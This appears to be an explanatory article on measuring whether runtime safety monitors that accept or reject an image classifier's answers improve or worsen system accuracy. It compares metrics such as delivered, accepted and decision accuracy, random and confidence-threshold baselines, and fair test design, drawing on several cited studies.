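# Measuring whether a safety monitor improves or worsens a classifier's accuracy

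## What a safety monitor does to a classifier's answers

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph of a road sign, for example, it returns "stop" or "speed limit 50". A safety monitor is a second component that accepts or rejects each of the classifier's answers while the system runs. Engineers add monitors where a wrong answer could hurt someone, as in self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones. They still need monitors after testing the classifier, because it learns from examples and so has no written specification to check it against. A neural network, the type of model behind most image classifiers, can also return a wrong class with a confidence score of 100%.

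Safety monitors are older than machine learning. In traditional safety engineering, a monitor applies simple rules to sensor readings. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of an industrial robot that must not hit a person. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures. Image classification rarely allows such a check, because no simple sensor can confirm that a picture shows a stop sign. Developers therefore build most monitors for classifiers from the same training data as the classifier, and these monitors let some wrong answers through and discard some correct ones. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) therefore examines whether a monitor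 "improves or worsens" the accuracy of the whole system.

### From input to fallback

The benchmark simulates a stream of images that arrive one at a time. The classifier assigns each image a class. The monitor then checks the image, the values inside the classifier's network, the class with its confidence score, or some combination of these. If the monitor raises an alarm, the system cancels the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the system passes the answer to whatever uses it, such as the software that controls a car's brakes.

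*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) represents the classifier as a function *f* and the monitor as a function *m*. For each input, *m* returns 1 if the monitor rejects the classifier's answer and 0 if it accepts it. The monitor's output doesn't include a class.

Some monitors need only the input, so they can run before the classifier. When they do, rejected images never reach the classifier. An evaluator still has to run the classifier on those images to find out whether each rejection was necessary.

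A fallback then handles the rejected input. It may be a person, a second model or a safe stop. The survey describes systems that return control to a human driver, brake in an emergency, switch to a simpler controller that does not depend on the faulty component, or compute a new answer from a backup sensor. None of these is safe in every situation. A human driver may have too little time to react, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a highway. Other fallbacks change the answer itself. If a classifier gives similar scores to "car" and "truck", for instance, the system could report the broader class "vehicle". The survey treats such changes as recovery, a separate step from detecting the error, and notes that most studies of monitors cover only detection. Those studies measure which answers the monitor rejected, but not what happened to the rejected inputs.

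### Where a monitor gets its evidence

A monitor can draw on the classifier's input, its internal values or its output. Guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, lists the same three targets for monitoring, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026).

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built an input monitor for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They measured these properties across the training images and set cut-offs at the extremes of each. The monitor rejects any new image that falls outside the range on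 even one property. This check is simple and works with any model because it uses only the image, but it therefore can't show how well a particular model handles a dark or hazy image. According to the paper, simple image statistics are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting unfamiliar kinds of objects.

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next, and internal monitors use these numbers. For a "box" monitor, developers choose a layer and record the lowest and highest value of each of its numbers over the training images. These ranges form a box, and the monitor rejects an input whose values fall outside it. Valentin and colleagues propose a more selective check for a network that locates the corners of a runway. They break its internal values down into features, some of which correspond to the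 runway itself (edges, threshold markings) and others to incidental matters such as haze or colour. The system can then discard a prediction when too few of the runway features are present. For internal monitors in general, it is difficult to choose the layer and what to compute from it. The survey found that different choices work best on different datasets, with no agreed guidance on which to use.

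The simplest output monitor checks the classifier's confidence. Most classifiers give each class a score between 0 and 1 and return the class with the highest score; the monitor rejects the answer if that score is below a threshold such as 0.8. This adds very little computation, but it misses errors the network makes with high confidence. Researchers have devised several corrections to the raw scores. These have shown promise at flagging unusual inputs, but the survey reports that they appear to perform worse at detecting the model's actual errors.

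### Unusual inputs are not the same as errors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the classifier's training data. It may show something that belongs to none of the classes, such as a dog crossing the road when the classifier has no class for dogs. It may also show a familiar object through fog or a faulty camera, or be an image that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier. Much research on monitors is about detecting OOD inputs, on the assumption that a network performs well on data similar to its training data and badly on everything else.

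Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this reasoning fails in both directions. In one example, their network correctly classified 93.7% of the original test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they brightened the images, accuracy fell to 80.4% at the first step, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the images become OOD, but a monitor that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one (80.4% against 19.6%).

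The network also made errors on familiar inputs. It misclassified 6.3% (calculated) of the ordinary test images and 127 of its 50,000 training images. A monitor that accepts everything resembling the training data accepts these wrong answers too.

Guérin and colleagues knew which of their test images were OOD, so they could simulate a flawless OOD detector and count the classifier errors it would catch. They did this for 27 OOD datasets and two networks. Inputs from new classes are the most favourable case for the detector, because the classifier cannot be right about them and every rejection is justified. Even there, in at least half of the experiments, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on ordinary images. With corrupted or attacked images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers. The 7% figure depends on the mix of images. Every image from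 a new class counts as an error that the detector catches, so a test set with fewer of them would have raised the share of errors it missed.

The runway experiment gives an idea of how many correct answers a monitor can reject. On images with a medium level of artificial fog, the model of Dario and colleagues was right about 74% of the time (arithmetic). Their input monitor rejected about 76% of the images that the model got wrong, but also about 79% of those that it got right (arithmetic). The researchers consider a high rejection rate on such images acceptable because this kind of corruption is fairly rare in operation. That is a reasonable defence of the monitor as a precaution, but it depends on how rare the fog is.

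A monitor can also be wrong about the input and still help. Suppose it flags an ordinary image as OOD, and the classifier happens to have misclassified that image. The flag is a false alarm, but it cancels a wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues' benchmark therefore scores each decision twice, once for whether the monitor identified OOD data correctly and once for its effect on the system, which is the only one of the two scores that bears on accuracy.

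Guérin and colleagues therefore define the ideal monitor as one that rejects exactly the classifier's wrong answers. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set rejection thresholds, uses the same standard, whether or not the input is OOD. So the ideal monitor is specific to one classifier, because another network trained on the same data is likely to make different errors.

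### The four outcomes

Each answer is either right or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. In an invented example with 1,000 inputs, the classifier gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The monitor rejects 150 answers, 90 of them right and 60 wrong.

| Classifier's answer | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
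| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The monitor accepted 810 correct answers, which are the system's useful output, and rejected 60 wrong ones, which is its purpose. It also mistakenly accepted 40 wrong answers, which reduces safety because the rest of the system treats them as correct. Finally, it mistakenly rejected 90 correct answers, which reduces availability, the system's readiness to do its job.

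Real monitors can do considerably worse than the one in the invented example. Dario and colleagues tested theirs on 2,212 simulated landing images without added corruption. Their model is an object detector rather than a classifier, but they count each image as right or wrong, so the same table applies. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The researchers combined three monitors: the input monitor, a box monitor, and a check that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the conditions they had designed the system for. Together, the monitors rejected wrong answers on 9.7% of the images and accepted wrong answers on 10.5%. They also rejected correct answers on 31.1%, which leaves 48.7% correct and accepted (by subtraction). The monitors thus removed about half of the errors and nearly four in ten of the correct answers, whereas the monitor in the invented example removes 60%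 of the errors and one in ten of the correct answers.

### Why a rejection cannot correct an answer

A monitor that only accepts or rejects answers can remove an answer but cannot replace it. In the example, the 60 wrong answers that the monitor catches become missing answers, and the rest of the system receives at most the 900 correct answers that the classifier produced.

This limit holds however good the monitor is. An ideal monitor would accept the 900 correct answers and reject the 100 wrong ones. A monitor that never rejects anything would accept the same 900 correct answers, along with the 100 wrong ones. Guerin and colleagues call this the "null" monitor and use it to represent the classifier alone. Any monitor that rejects even one correct answer accepts fewer than 900 of them. At the opposite extreme from the null monitor, the input monitor in the runway experiment rejected all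 of the most strongly brightened images, including the 39.5% on which the model was right.

Only the fallback can produce new correct answers. A person who examines the 150 rejected inputs may correct some of the 60 errors, but may also misclassify some of the 90 inputs that the classifier got right. Any change in accuracy then depends on both the monitor and how careful the person is. If the fallback is a safe stop, the 150 inputs go unanswered.

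Whether the monitor improves accuracy therefore depends on how one counts rejections. In the example, accuracy falls from 90% to 81% if a rejection counts as a failure to answer correctly, but rises to about 95% if the calculation excludes rejected inputs.

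## Setting up a fair comparison with and without the monitor

The 81% and the 95% come from the same four counts. An evaluator who records those counts can decide later how to treat a rejection, but changing the metric cannot correct counts from a faulty test.

### The procedure

The evaluator first freezes the classifier, which means nobody trains it further or changes its settings until the comparison is over. This step must come first because many monitors use the classifier's internal values or confidence scores, which change whenever the classifier does.

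Next, the evaluator builds the monitor and fixes all its settings, including the threshold at which it rejects an answer, using data kept out of the test. For monitors that learn what a normal input looks like, Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out the training images that the frozen classifier gets wrong. These images tend to be outliers, so they stretch the box in a box monitor and make it accept inputs it should reject. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, a box monitor caught 77% of the classifier's errors instead of 75%, averaged over 54 test situations, while its rejection precision (the share of rejected answers that were wrong) stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but leaving out these images takes almost no extra work.

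The evaluator then runs the classifier with and without the monitor on the same inputs, because two separate samples of images could differ in difficulty. If the monitor only accepts or rejects answers, a single pass is enough to compare accuracy. The classifier answers every input, the monitor accepts or rejects each answer, and ignoring the rejections gives the result for the classifier alone. Any difference between the two results then comes from the monitor's rejections.

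For each input, the evaluator records the true label, the classifier's answer, the monitor's verdict, and the time and memory each component used. It also helps to record the classifier's confidence score and whether the input was normal or disturbed, since later steps need both. Test collections come with true labels, but in operation nobody knows the right answer at the time, so engineers have to store the inputs and label them afterwards, as Ferreira and colleagues point out in their survey.

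Pairing takes more work when a rejection changes what happens next. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied a simulated car driven by a neural network. A monitor measured distances with a laser and applied the brakes when a crash seemed near. The researchers recorded every action of the network in a run without the monitor, then replayed those actions with it. During the replay they logged the monitor's alarms but kept the brakes disconnected until two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. A drawback is that unnecessary braking could never cause an accident in their simulation, whereas on a real road another car might hit the braking car from behind.

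### A benchmark adapted from fault injection

Engineers have long tested safeguards by fault injection, causing a fault on purpose and checking whether the safeguard handles it. Ferreira and colleagues adapted their 2021 benchmark from a fault-injection method called FARM, named after the four things a tester has to specify: faults, activations (the normal workload), readouts and measures. For an image classifier, the faults are disturbances or unfamiliar images, and the activations are images like the training data. The readouts are the records kept for each input, and the measures are the metrics the evaluator calculates from them.

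The normal images in the benchmark came from CIFAR-10 and a collection of German road signs in 43 classes. The researchers altered them with noise, snow, fog, rotation, simulated sensor failures and deliberate attacks. They also added images from classes the classifier had not been trained on. In all, they produced 79 test sets, keeping the different kinds of disturbance separate. The benchmark takes the classifier and the monitor ready-made, so a tester can replace the monitor without changing anything else.

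The images arrive in random order, which works for monitors that check each image separately. But some monitors compare successive video frames, for instance to detect an object that keeps appearing and disappearing, and these need the frames in their original order.

### Two scorings of the same verdict

The benchmark's two scores, for spotting OOD inputs and for preventing errors, depend on three yes-or-no facts about each input, which gives eight cases.

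| Input | Classifier's answer | Monitor | Score for spotting OOD inputs | Score for preventing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Correct | Accepts | Right | Right |
| Normal | Correct | Rejects | False alarm | False alarm |
| Normal | Wrong | Accepts | Right | Missed error |
| Normal | Wrong | Rejects | False alarm | Right |
| OOD | Correct | Accepts | Missed input | Right |
| OOD | Correct | Rejects | Right | False alarm |
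| OOD | Wrong | Accepts | Missed input | Missed error |
| OOD | Wrong | Rejects | Right | Right |

The two scorings disagree in four cases, each involving either a wrong answer on a normal image or a correct answer on an OOD image. If the classifier never produced either, the scorings would be identical. To switch between them, the evaluator only has to change the labels that mark which inputs the monitor should have rejected.

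The benchmark makes an exception for images from classes the classifier wasn't trained on. It counts every rejection of such an image as correct and every acceptance as a missed error, regardless of the classifier's output, on the grounds that relying on the classifier for these images is unsafe even if the result happens to look right.

This works well for a photograph of a frog shown to a road-sign classifier. It is less clear that it works for one of the benchmark's own tests, which uses Belgian road signs as the unknown classes for a classifier trained on German ones. Many signs look alike in the two countries, so the classifier could name some Belgian signs correctly, and the exception would still count it as an error if the monitor accepted those answers. Guérin and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing collections whose classes never overlap.

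The exception also makes unknown classes an easy test for an overcautious monitor, because one that rejects everything gets a perfect score on these images. An evaluator should therefore report results on these images separately. They also lower the baseline. If a classifier is 90% accurate on 1,000 normal images, adding 1,000 images of unknown classes lowers its accuracy to 45%.

### Why the comparison must score prevented errors

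Scoring a monitor on OOD detection is practical because whether an image counts as OOD doesn't depend on the classifier, so the same labels work for any network. But the classifier can fail on normal images and succeed on OOD ones. A monitor can instead be scored on how well it detects the classifier's errors. In their August 2022 paper on unified metrics, Guerin and colleagues did not claim that either method was better. By November, the same four researchers were arguing that evaluators should always score error detection.

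In that second paper, Guérin and colleagues tested whether OOD scores at least reliably indicate how well a monitor catches errors. They used three image collections, namely CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They combined each with nine OOD sets. Three of these contained unknown classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images that an attack algorithm had altered. With two network designs, this gave 54 test situations.

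Besides simulating a flawless OOD detector, the researchers ran six real monitors in all 54 situations. They compared each pair of monitors using a statistical test for paired results, scoring them first on errors and then on OOD detection, and the two scorings gave different results. The box monitor was clearly the most cautious of the six when scored on errors, catching the largest share of them, but not when scored on OOD detection. The benefit of ReAct, an add-on that clips the highest values in a network's last layer, was also clearer when the researchers scored errors. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD score could therefore pick the wrong one.

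The ranking deserves some caution. Five of the six monitors need a threshold, and the researchers gave each the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances the share of targets caught against the share of rejections that were correct. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples of the inputs the monitor should reject, which a developer usually lacks before deployment. The box monitor has no threshold, so it did not benefit from this tuning.

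Whatever the ranking, it makes sense to score errors directly because they are easy to observe. Anyone with labelled test images can check whether each answer was right. Researchers use a substitute measure when the thing they care about is hard to observe, but here the substitute, whether an image is OOD, is harder to determine than the errors themselves, as the brightened photographs showed.

Dario and colleagues later refined the argument. They keep OOD monitoring as a separate category but restrict it to monitors that use only the input and any accompanying sensor data. They put monitors of internal values and outputs in a different category, because an odd pattern inside the network might come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one. They say that evaluators should always judge these monitors by whether the classifier was right, and in their runway experiment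 they judged the input monitor that way as well. Three of the five researchers also worked on the earlier paper, so this is not independent support for its position.

### Three baselines

A count of prevented errors means little without a comparison. The first comparison is with the null monitor, which never rejects anything. It gives the baseline accuracy, but almost any other monitor will prevent more errors.

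Random rejection is a more demanding standard. If a monitor rejects 15% of the answers, one can ask what would have happened if the system had discarded 15% of them by lottery. A lottery takes the same share of correct and wrong answers, so

*wrong answers rejected at random = number of rejections × classifier's error rate*

In the earlier example, the classifier got 10% of 1,000 answers wrong, and the monitor rejected 150 answers. Rejecting 150 at random would have removed about 15 wrong answers and 135 correct ones, while the monitor removed 60 wrong answers and 90 correct ones.

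The third baseline is a threshold on the classifier's own confidence, which the evaluator sets so that it rejects about as many answers as the monitor. Guérin and colleagues included it among their six monitors. Suppose it removes 55 wrong answers in the example:

| Method | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0 | 0 |
| Random rejection | 15 | 135 |
| Confidence threshold | 55 | 95 |
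| Monitor | 60 | 90 |

The monitor is far better than chance, but it catches only five more errors than a check the developer could have added with almost no effort.

Comparing a monitor with a random baseline can change how its published figures look. Guerin and colleagues tested two simple monitors on a mixture of ordinary and altered-brightness images from CIFAR-10. The classifier was wrong on about 32.5% of the mixture (calculated from the published figures). One monitor, which used the classifier's internal values, rejected wrong answers on 7.4% of the images and correct answers on 15.4%, or 22.8% in all. Rejecting images at random at that rate would also have removed wrong answers on 7.4% of the images (22.8% × 32.5%). By this calculation, the monitor was no better than chance.

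The other monitor used an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to compress images. It rejected wrong answers on 18.4% of the images. Rejecting images at random at the same rate would have caught wrong answers on about 15.8% (calculated here), so the monitor did slightly better than chance. It also discarded about twice as many correct answers as the first monitor. The researchers attribute this to the monitor having no information about the classifier's predictions, but it also rejected more than twice as many images overall. They aimed to demonstrate metrics, not to build good monitors, and their example shows how easily a monitor that rejects few images can be mistaken for one that is good at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

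Ferreira and colleagues also compare each monitor with chance, but they use a correlation score that runs from −1 to 1, where random verdicts score 0.

An evaluator can apply the random baseline by using the formula or by shuffling the recorded verdicts among the inputs many times. Shuffling them separately within each kind of input is a stricter check. For example, a monitor might reject every foggy image and accept every clear one. If the classifier makes more errors in fog, this monitor will beat the random baseline over the whole test, even though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within either kind of weather.

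### How the mix of inputs sets the result

Most monitors behave differently on normal and disturbed inputs, so their overall result depends on the proportion of each in the test. In another invented example, a classifier gets 95% of normal images right and 50% of disturbed ones. The monitor rejects 10 wrong answers and 40 correct ones per 1,000 normal images, and 400 wrong answers and 200 correct ones per 1,000 disturbed images. The table shows the results for three mixtures of 1,000 images.

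| Share of disturbed images | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 42 |
| 13% | 61 | 61 |
| 50% | 205 | 120 |

Every row uses the same classifier and monitor. When half the images are disturbed, the monitor removes far more wrong answers than correct ones. When 1% are disturbed, which may be closer to ordinary driving, it removes three correct answers for each wrong one.

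The same effect appears in the benchmark of Ferreira and colleagues, who acknowledge that the proportion of normal and OOD images can influence the results. In some of their tests, the box monitor flagged every image as OOD. The precision of such a monitor equals the share of OOD images in the test, so it was 14% on CIFAR-10 with heavy snow and 31% on attacked German road signs.

Readers can also use published rates to check whether a comparison used the same mix of normal and out-of-distribution (OOD) images for every monitor. In the test with German road signs as normal images and CIFAR-10 as the unknown classes, the OOD share calculated from the precision and error rates is about 80% for two of the monitors but only about 17% for the third. The shares would match if all three had processed the same images, so either the mixes differed or one of the printed figures is wrong. A table of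 raw counts would have shown which.

The safest course is to test each condition separately and combine the results afterwards. Dario and colleagues kept their ordinary landing images apart from the disturbed versions, which had five kinds of disturbance at three strengths each. Readers can then weight each condition by how often they expect it in operation. The metrics of Guerin and colleagues similarly average over situations according to their likelihood, which is hard to know. They assumed that their test images were representative, and said that in practice this claim would need strong justification.

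The choice of disturbances matters as well as their number. Dario and colleagues altered the images but left the recorded position and attitude of the aircraft unchanged, so their flight-conditions monitor could not detect the changes. They designed these images to test the other two monitors. If they had judged all three monitors on these images, the flight-conditions monitor would have looked useless. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend starting from a safety analysis of the application and testing the monitor against every threat the analysis identifies.

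### Leaks, tuning and retraining

Test data can leak into training even when no image appears in both sets. Dario and colleagues had many very similar pictures of each runway, and a random split would have put near-copies in both the training and test sets. They therefore divided the data by runway, with 22 runways for training, 5 for checking the model during development and 79 others for the test.

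A leak makes the classifier look more accurate than it is, which leaves the monitor fewer errors to catch. It can also hide the monitor's mistakes. A box monitor always accepts an image whose values fall within its ranges, so leaked images can never cause a false alarm.

Tuning the monitor on the test data is a subtler form of the same problem. ODIN, a monitor that adjusts the classifier's confidence scores, was originally calibrated with OOD images. Ferreira and colleagues consider this unrealistic because nobody knows in advance what kind of data will arrive in operation. They set up all their monitors with normal images only and report that this drastically lowers performance. An evaluator should therefore state which data determined each setting, and should set the confidence threshold in the same way as the monitor, because a carefully tuned monitor will usually beat a carelessly chosen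 threshold.

Retraining the classifier when adding the monitor also makes the comparison unfair, because either change could affect accuracy. Dario and colleagues avoid this by allowing the monitor to read any value inside the model but not to modify the model. Some monitoring methods do require retraining. For those, the evaluator needs to test the original classifier, the retrained classifier alone, and the retrained classifier with its monitor. The difference between the first two results shows the effect of retraining, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of the monitor.

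### The result holds for one classifier

Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitoring method is not guaranteed to perform similarly with another model or in another setting. This also applies to a later version of the same classifier, even one that makes fewer errors, as Terrosi and colleagues show with a simulated car.

The researchers saved five versions of the driving network during training and left the monitor unchanged. They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four sets of random events. The table compares crashes per kilometre for the second version and the fifth, which had the most training.

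| Traffic | Version 2 alone | Version 5 alone | Version 2 with monitor | Version 5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.192 | 0.220 |

The monitor made every version safer. At every level of traffic, version 5 crashed less often than version 2 when both drove alone, but more often when both drove with the monitor. In normal traffic, the share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%. The researchers attribute this to training, through which the network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to step in. Fewer dangerous situations remained, but a larger proportion were ones the monitor couldn't deal with.

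If the monitor had prevented the same share of crashes with version 5 as it did with version 2, version 5 would have had 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The actual figure was 0.174, so a prediction based on version 2 would have been 39% too low.

The difference in normal traffic is tiny, and the car was still very unsafe when the researchers stopped training. They say the result proves that such reversals can happen but does not show how common they are. Their network steered a car rather than classifying images, but the same could happen to a classifier. Suppose further training reduces the errors in the earlier example from 100 to 70, mostly by correcting ones the monitor used to catch. If the monitor now rejects 25 wrong answers instead of 60, it accepts 45 instead of 40. The classifier's accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, but the system passes on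 more wrong answers.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the network and the monitor together after every change to the network, which is much more work than testing each alone. Frequent updates also require new test images, because images that developers have used to decide on several updates are no longer separate from development.

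## How to count a rejected answer

A rejected answer is awkward to count because the classifier produced it but the system did not use it. An evaluator can count it as a failure, leave it out, credit the monitor if the answer was wrong, or count the fallback's output instead. These choices give four different accuracies for the same monitor, some above the baseline and some below.

The formulas use the four counts from the 1,000-input example: correct answers accepted (CA, 810), wrong answers accepted (WA, 40), correct answers rejected (CR, 90) and wrong answers rejected (WR, 60). *N* is the number of inputs, and *F* is the number of rejected inputs that the fallback gets right. All the example's results come from arithmetic on these quantities.

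| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | (CA + CR) / N | 0.90 |
| Delivered accuracy | CA / N | 0.81 |
| Accepted accuracy | CA / (CA + WA) | 0.953 |
| Decision accuracy | (CA + WR) / N | 0.87 |
| Accuracy with fallback, if the fallback is right 95% of the time | (CA + F) / N | 0.9525 |
| Accuracy with fallback, if the fallback is right 50% of the time | (CA + F) / N | 0.885 |

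### Delivered accuracy

Delivered accuracy counts every rejection as a failure. It can never exceed the baseline, because the two differ only by the correct answers that the monitor rejected:

*delivered accuracy = baseline accuracy − CR / N*

In the example, delivered accuracy is 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. The number of errors the monitor catches has no effect, so delivered accuracy would still be 0.81 if the monitor had caught all 100 errors or none.

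Delivered accuracy therefore measures how much useful output the monitor removes, but not its benefits. It makes sense as the main score only where an unanswered input is as bad as a wrong answer. An unattended parcel-sorting machine might be such a case, since a parcel arrives late whether it goes on the wrong belt or on none.

### Accepted accuracy

Accepted accuracy leaves out rejected answers. In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) call it supervised accuracy, since their word for a monitor is "supervisor". They argue that evaluating the classifier on rejected inputs makes no sense because the system ignores its output for them.

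Baseline accuracy is an average of the classifier's accuracy on the accepted inputs and its accuracy on the rejected ones, weighted by the size of each group. In the example, the classifier was right on 95.3% of the 850 accepted inputs and on 60% of the 150 rejected ones:

*0.85 × 0.953 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.90*

Baseline accuracy is a weighted average of the classifier's accuracy on accepted inputs and on rejected inputs, so accepted accuracy is above the baseline exactly when accuracy on the rejected inputs is below it. This happens when rejection precision is higher than the classifier's error rate. In the example, rejection precision is 40% and the error rate is 10%, so accepted accuracy is above the baseline.

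Any monitor that does even slightly better than random rejection will raise accepted accuracy. Weiss and Tonella tested up to eleven monitors on each of four image collections and found that accepted accuracy never fell below the baseline. They concluded that "anything is better than nothing", which is a fair summary of accepted accuracy but not of the other measures.

Accepted accuracy can also reach 100% even when the monitor is poor. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) note in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* that a monitor gets a perfect score whenever every answer it accepts is correct, even if it also rejects many correct answers. For example, a monitor that accepts only one answer out of 1,000 scores 100% if that answer is correct.

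For this reason, Weiss and Tonella say that evaluators should always consider accepted accuracy together with coverage. In one of their experiments, on distorted images of handwritten digits, a simple confidence threshold raised accuracy from 74% to 96% but accepted only 48% of the images. Delivered accuracy therefore fell to about 46% (0.96 × 0.48).

Accepted accuracy estimates the chance that an answer the monitor accepts is right, so it is most useful to whoever acts on those answers. For example, the designer of a car's braking software would need to know it.

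### Decision accuracy

Condessa and colleagues proposed decision accuracy under the name "classification quality". It counts two kinds of success: accepting a correct answer and rejecting a wrong one. Compared with the baseline, the system loses credit for the correct answers that the monitor rejected and gains credit for the errors that it caught:

*decision accuracy = baseline accuracy + (WR − CR) / N*

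In the example, this is 0.90 + 0.06 − 0.09 = 0.87. Decision accuracy rises when the monitor rejects more wrong answers than correct ones, that is, when rejection precision is above one half.

A monitor cannot meet this condition if it rejects too many answers. The classifier in the example makes 100 errors, so if a monitor rejects more than 200 answers, more than half of the rejected answers must be correct. In general, a monitor cannot raise decision accuracy if it rejects answers at more than twice the classifier's error rate. This makes decision accuracy hard to improve when the classifier is already very accurate.

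Condessa and colleagues illustrate their measures with a much weaker classifier. The system rejects 20% of its inputs and has an accepted accuracy of 62.5% and a decision accuracy of 65%. Correct accepted answers make up 50% of all inputs (0.80 × 0.625), so the monitor must have rejected wrong answers on another 15% and correct answers on the remaining 5%. That gives a rejection precision of 75%. The classifier alone was right on 55% of the inputs, so the monitor raised decision accuracy by ten percentage points.

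The researchers prove that accepted accuracy, decision accuracy and the share of rejected answers are always enough to recover all four counts, as shares of the total. If a paper gives these three figures, a reader can work out every other measure that depends only on the classifier and the monitor.

Decision accuracy has two advantages over accepted accuracy. It reaches 100% only for the ideal monitor, and it equals the baseline accuracy when the monitor rejects nothing, so an evaluator can compare it directly with the baseline.

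*Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015), by the same three researchers, describes a monitored system as equivalent, in the number of correct decisions, to an unmonitored classifier whose accuracy equals the system's decision accuracy. The numbers do match, but the outputs are very different. With a decision accuracy of 0.87, the system in the example gives 810 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 150 blanks. An unmonitored classifier with an accuracy of 0.87 would give 870 right answers and 130 wrong ones. Someone reading medical scans would probably prefer the monitored system, while someone sorting holiday photographs would probably prefer the unmonitored classifier.

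Ranking systems by decision accuracy treats a rejection as half as bad as an accepted error, even if that weighting doesn't suit the application. This follows from a formula in which Condessa and colleagues relate decision accuracy to the penalties for rejections and errors.

One can also object to giving any credit for rejections. In *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*, Weiss and Tonella (2023) discuss questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, some of which can't be answered from the paragraph. Many studies count an unanswerable question as correctly answered if the monitor rejects it. Weiss and Tonella consider this unrealistic, because "a refused prediction is certainly not equivalent to a correct one". Refusing is arguably the best possible response to a question with no answer, so their example is not the strongest. The objection is stronger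 against decision accuracy in general, which gives the same credit for refusing an input that did have a right answer.

Decision accuracy is also misleading when the classifier is wrong more often than right, because a monitor can then raise it by rejecting everything. This can easily happen in tests with many images from unknown classes. In the earlier example where such images lowered baseline accuracy to 45%, a monitor that rejected every image would have a decision accuracy of 55%.

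The measure works best for judging the monitor's choices before anyone has settled on a fallback. Even then, readers also need the share of rejected answers to see how many of the "correct decisions" produced no answer.

### Accuracy with fallback

Once a fallback handles the rejected inputs, its correct answers count too:

*accuracy with fallback = delivered accuracy + share rejected × fallback's accuracy on the rejected inputs*

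If the fallback is a person who gets 95% of the rejected inputs right, the result in the example is 0.81 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.9525. If the person gets only half of them right, it is 0.885. Using the monitor and fallback improves accuracy only if the person gets more than 60% of the rejected inputs right, because the classifier alone was right on 90 of those 150 inputs.

A fallback's general accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on rejected inputs. Monitors tend to reject blurred, dark or ambiguous images, which may also be difficult for a person or a second model. The evaluator therefore needs to test the fallback on the rejected inputs. If the fallback is a safe stop, accuracy with the fallback's answers included is the same as delivered accuracy.

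Weiss and Tonella tested a system that uses a second model as the fallback. A small model runs on the user's device, and the system accepts its answer only if its confidence passes a threshold. The system sends rejected inputs to a more accurate large model on a remote server, which charges for each use. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the small model alone was right on 67.8% of the images and the large one on 85.2%. By sending about 60% of the images to the large model, the system achieved practically the same accuracy as the large model alone. Sending a random 60% would have given about 78%, calculated from the two models' accuracies.

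With such a strong fallback, the combined system can easily beat the small classifier alone. An evaluator should also compare it with the fallback alone, which is harder to beat, whenever the fallback could handle every input. The combined system and the fallback give the same answers on rejected inputs, so any difference in accuracy comes from the accepted ones. The combined system is more accurate if the classifier does better on the accepted inputs than the fallback would have.

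In two of Weiss and Tonella's four tasks, combining a small model with a large one gave better results than using the large model alone. When the models labeled film reviews as positive or negative, the combination did slightly better while sending 68% of the reviews to the large model. The gain was larger on the Wikipedia questions that had an answer, a task in which the models produce text instead of choosing a class. The share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one rose from 69.5% to 72.2%, with 59% of the questions sent to the large model. Weiss and Tonella attribute such gains to the small model being right on some inputs that the large one gets wrong.

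These results leave out a second monitor, which can reject the large model's answers. With that monitor, some inputs would again get no answer, and the evaluator would have to decide how to count them.

Where the fallback produces answers, accuracy with fallback should be the main score, because it describes what the users of the whole system receive.

### The same monitor under each measure

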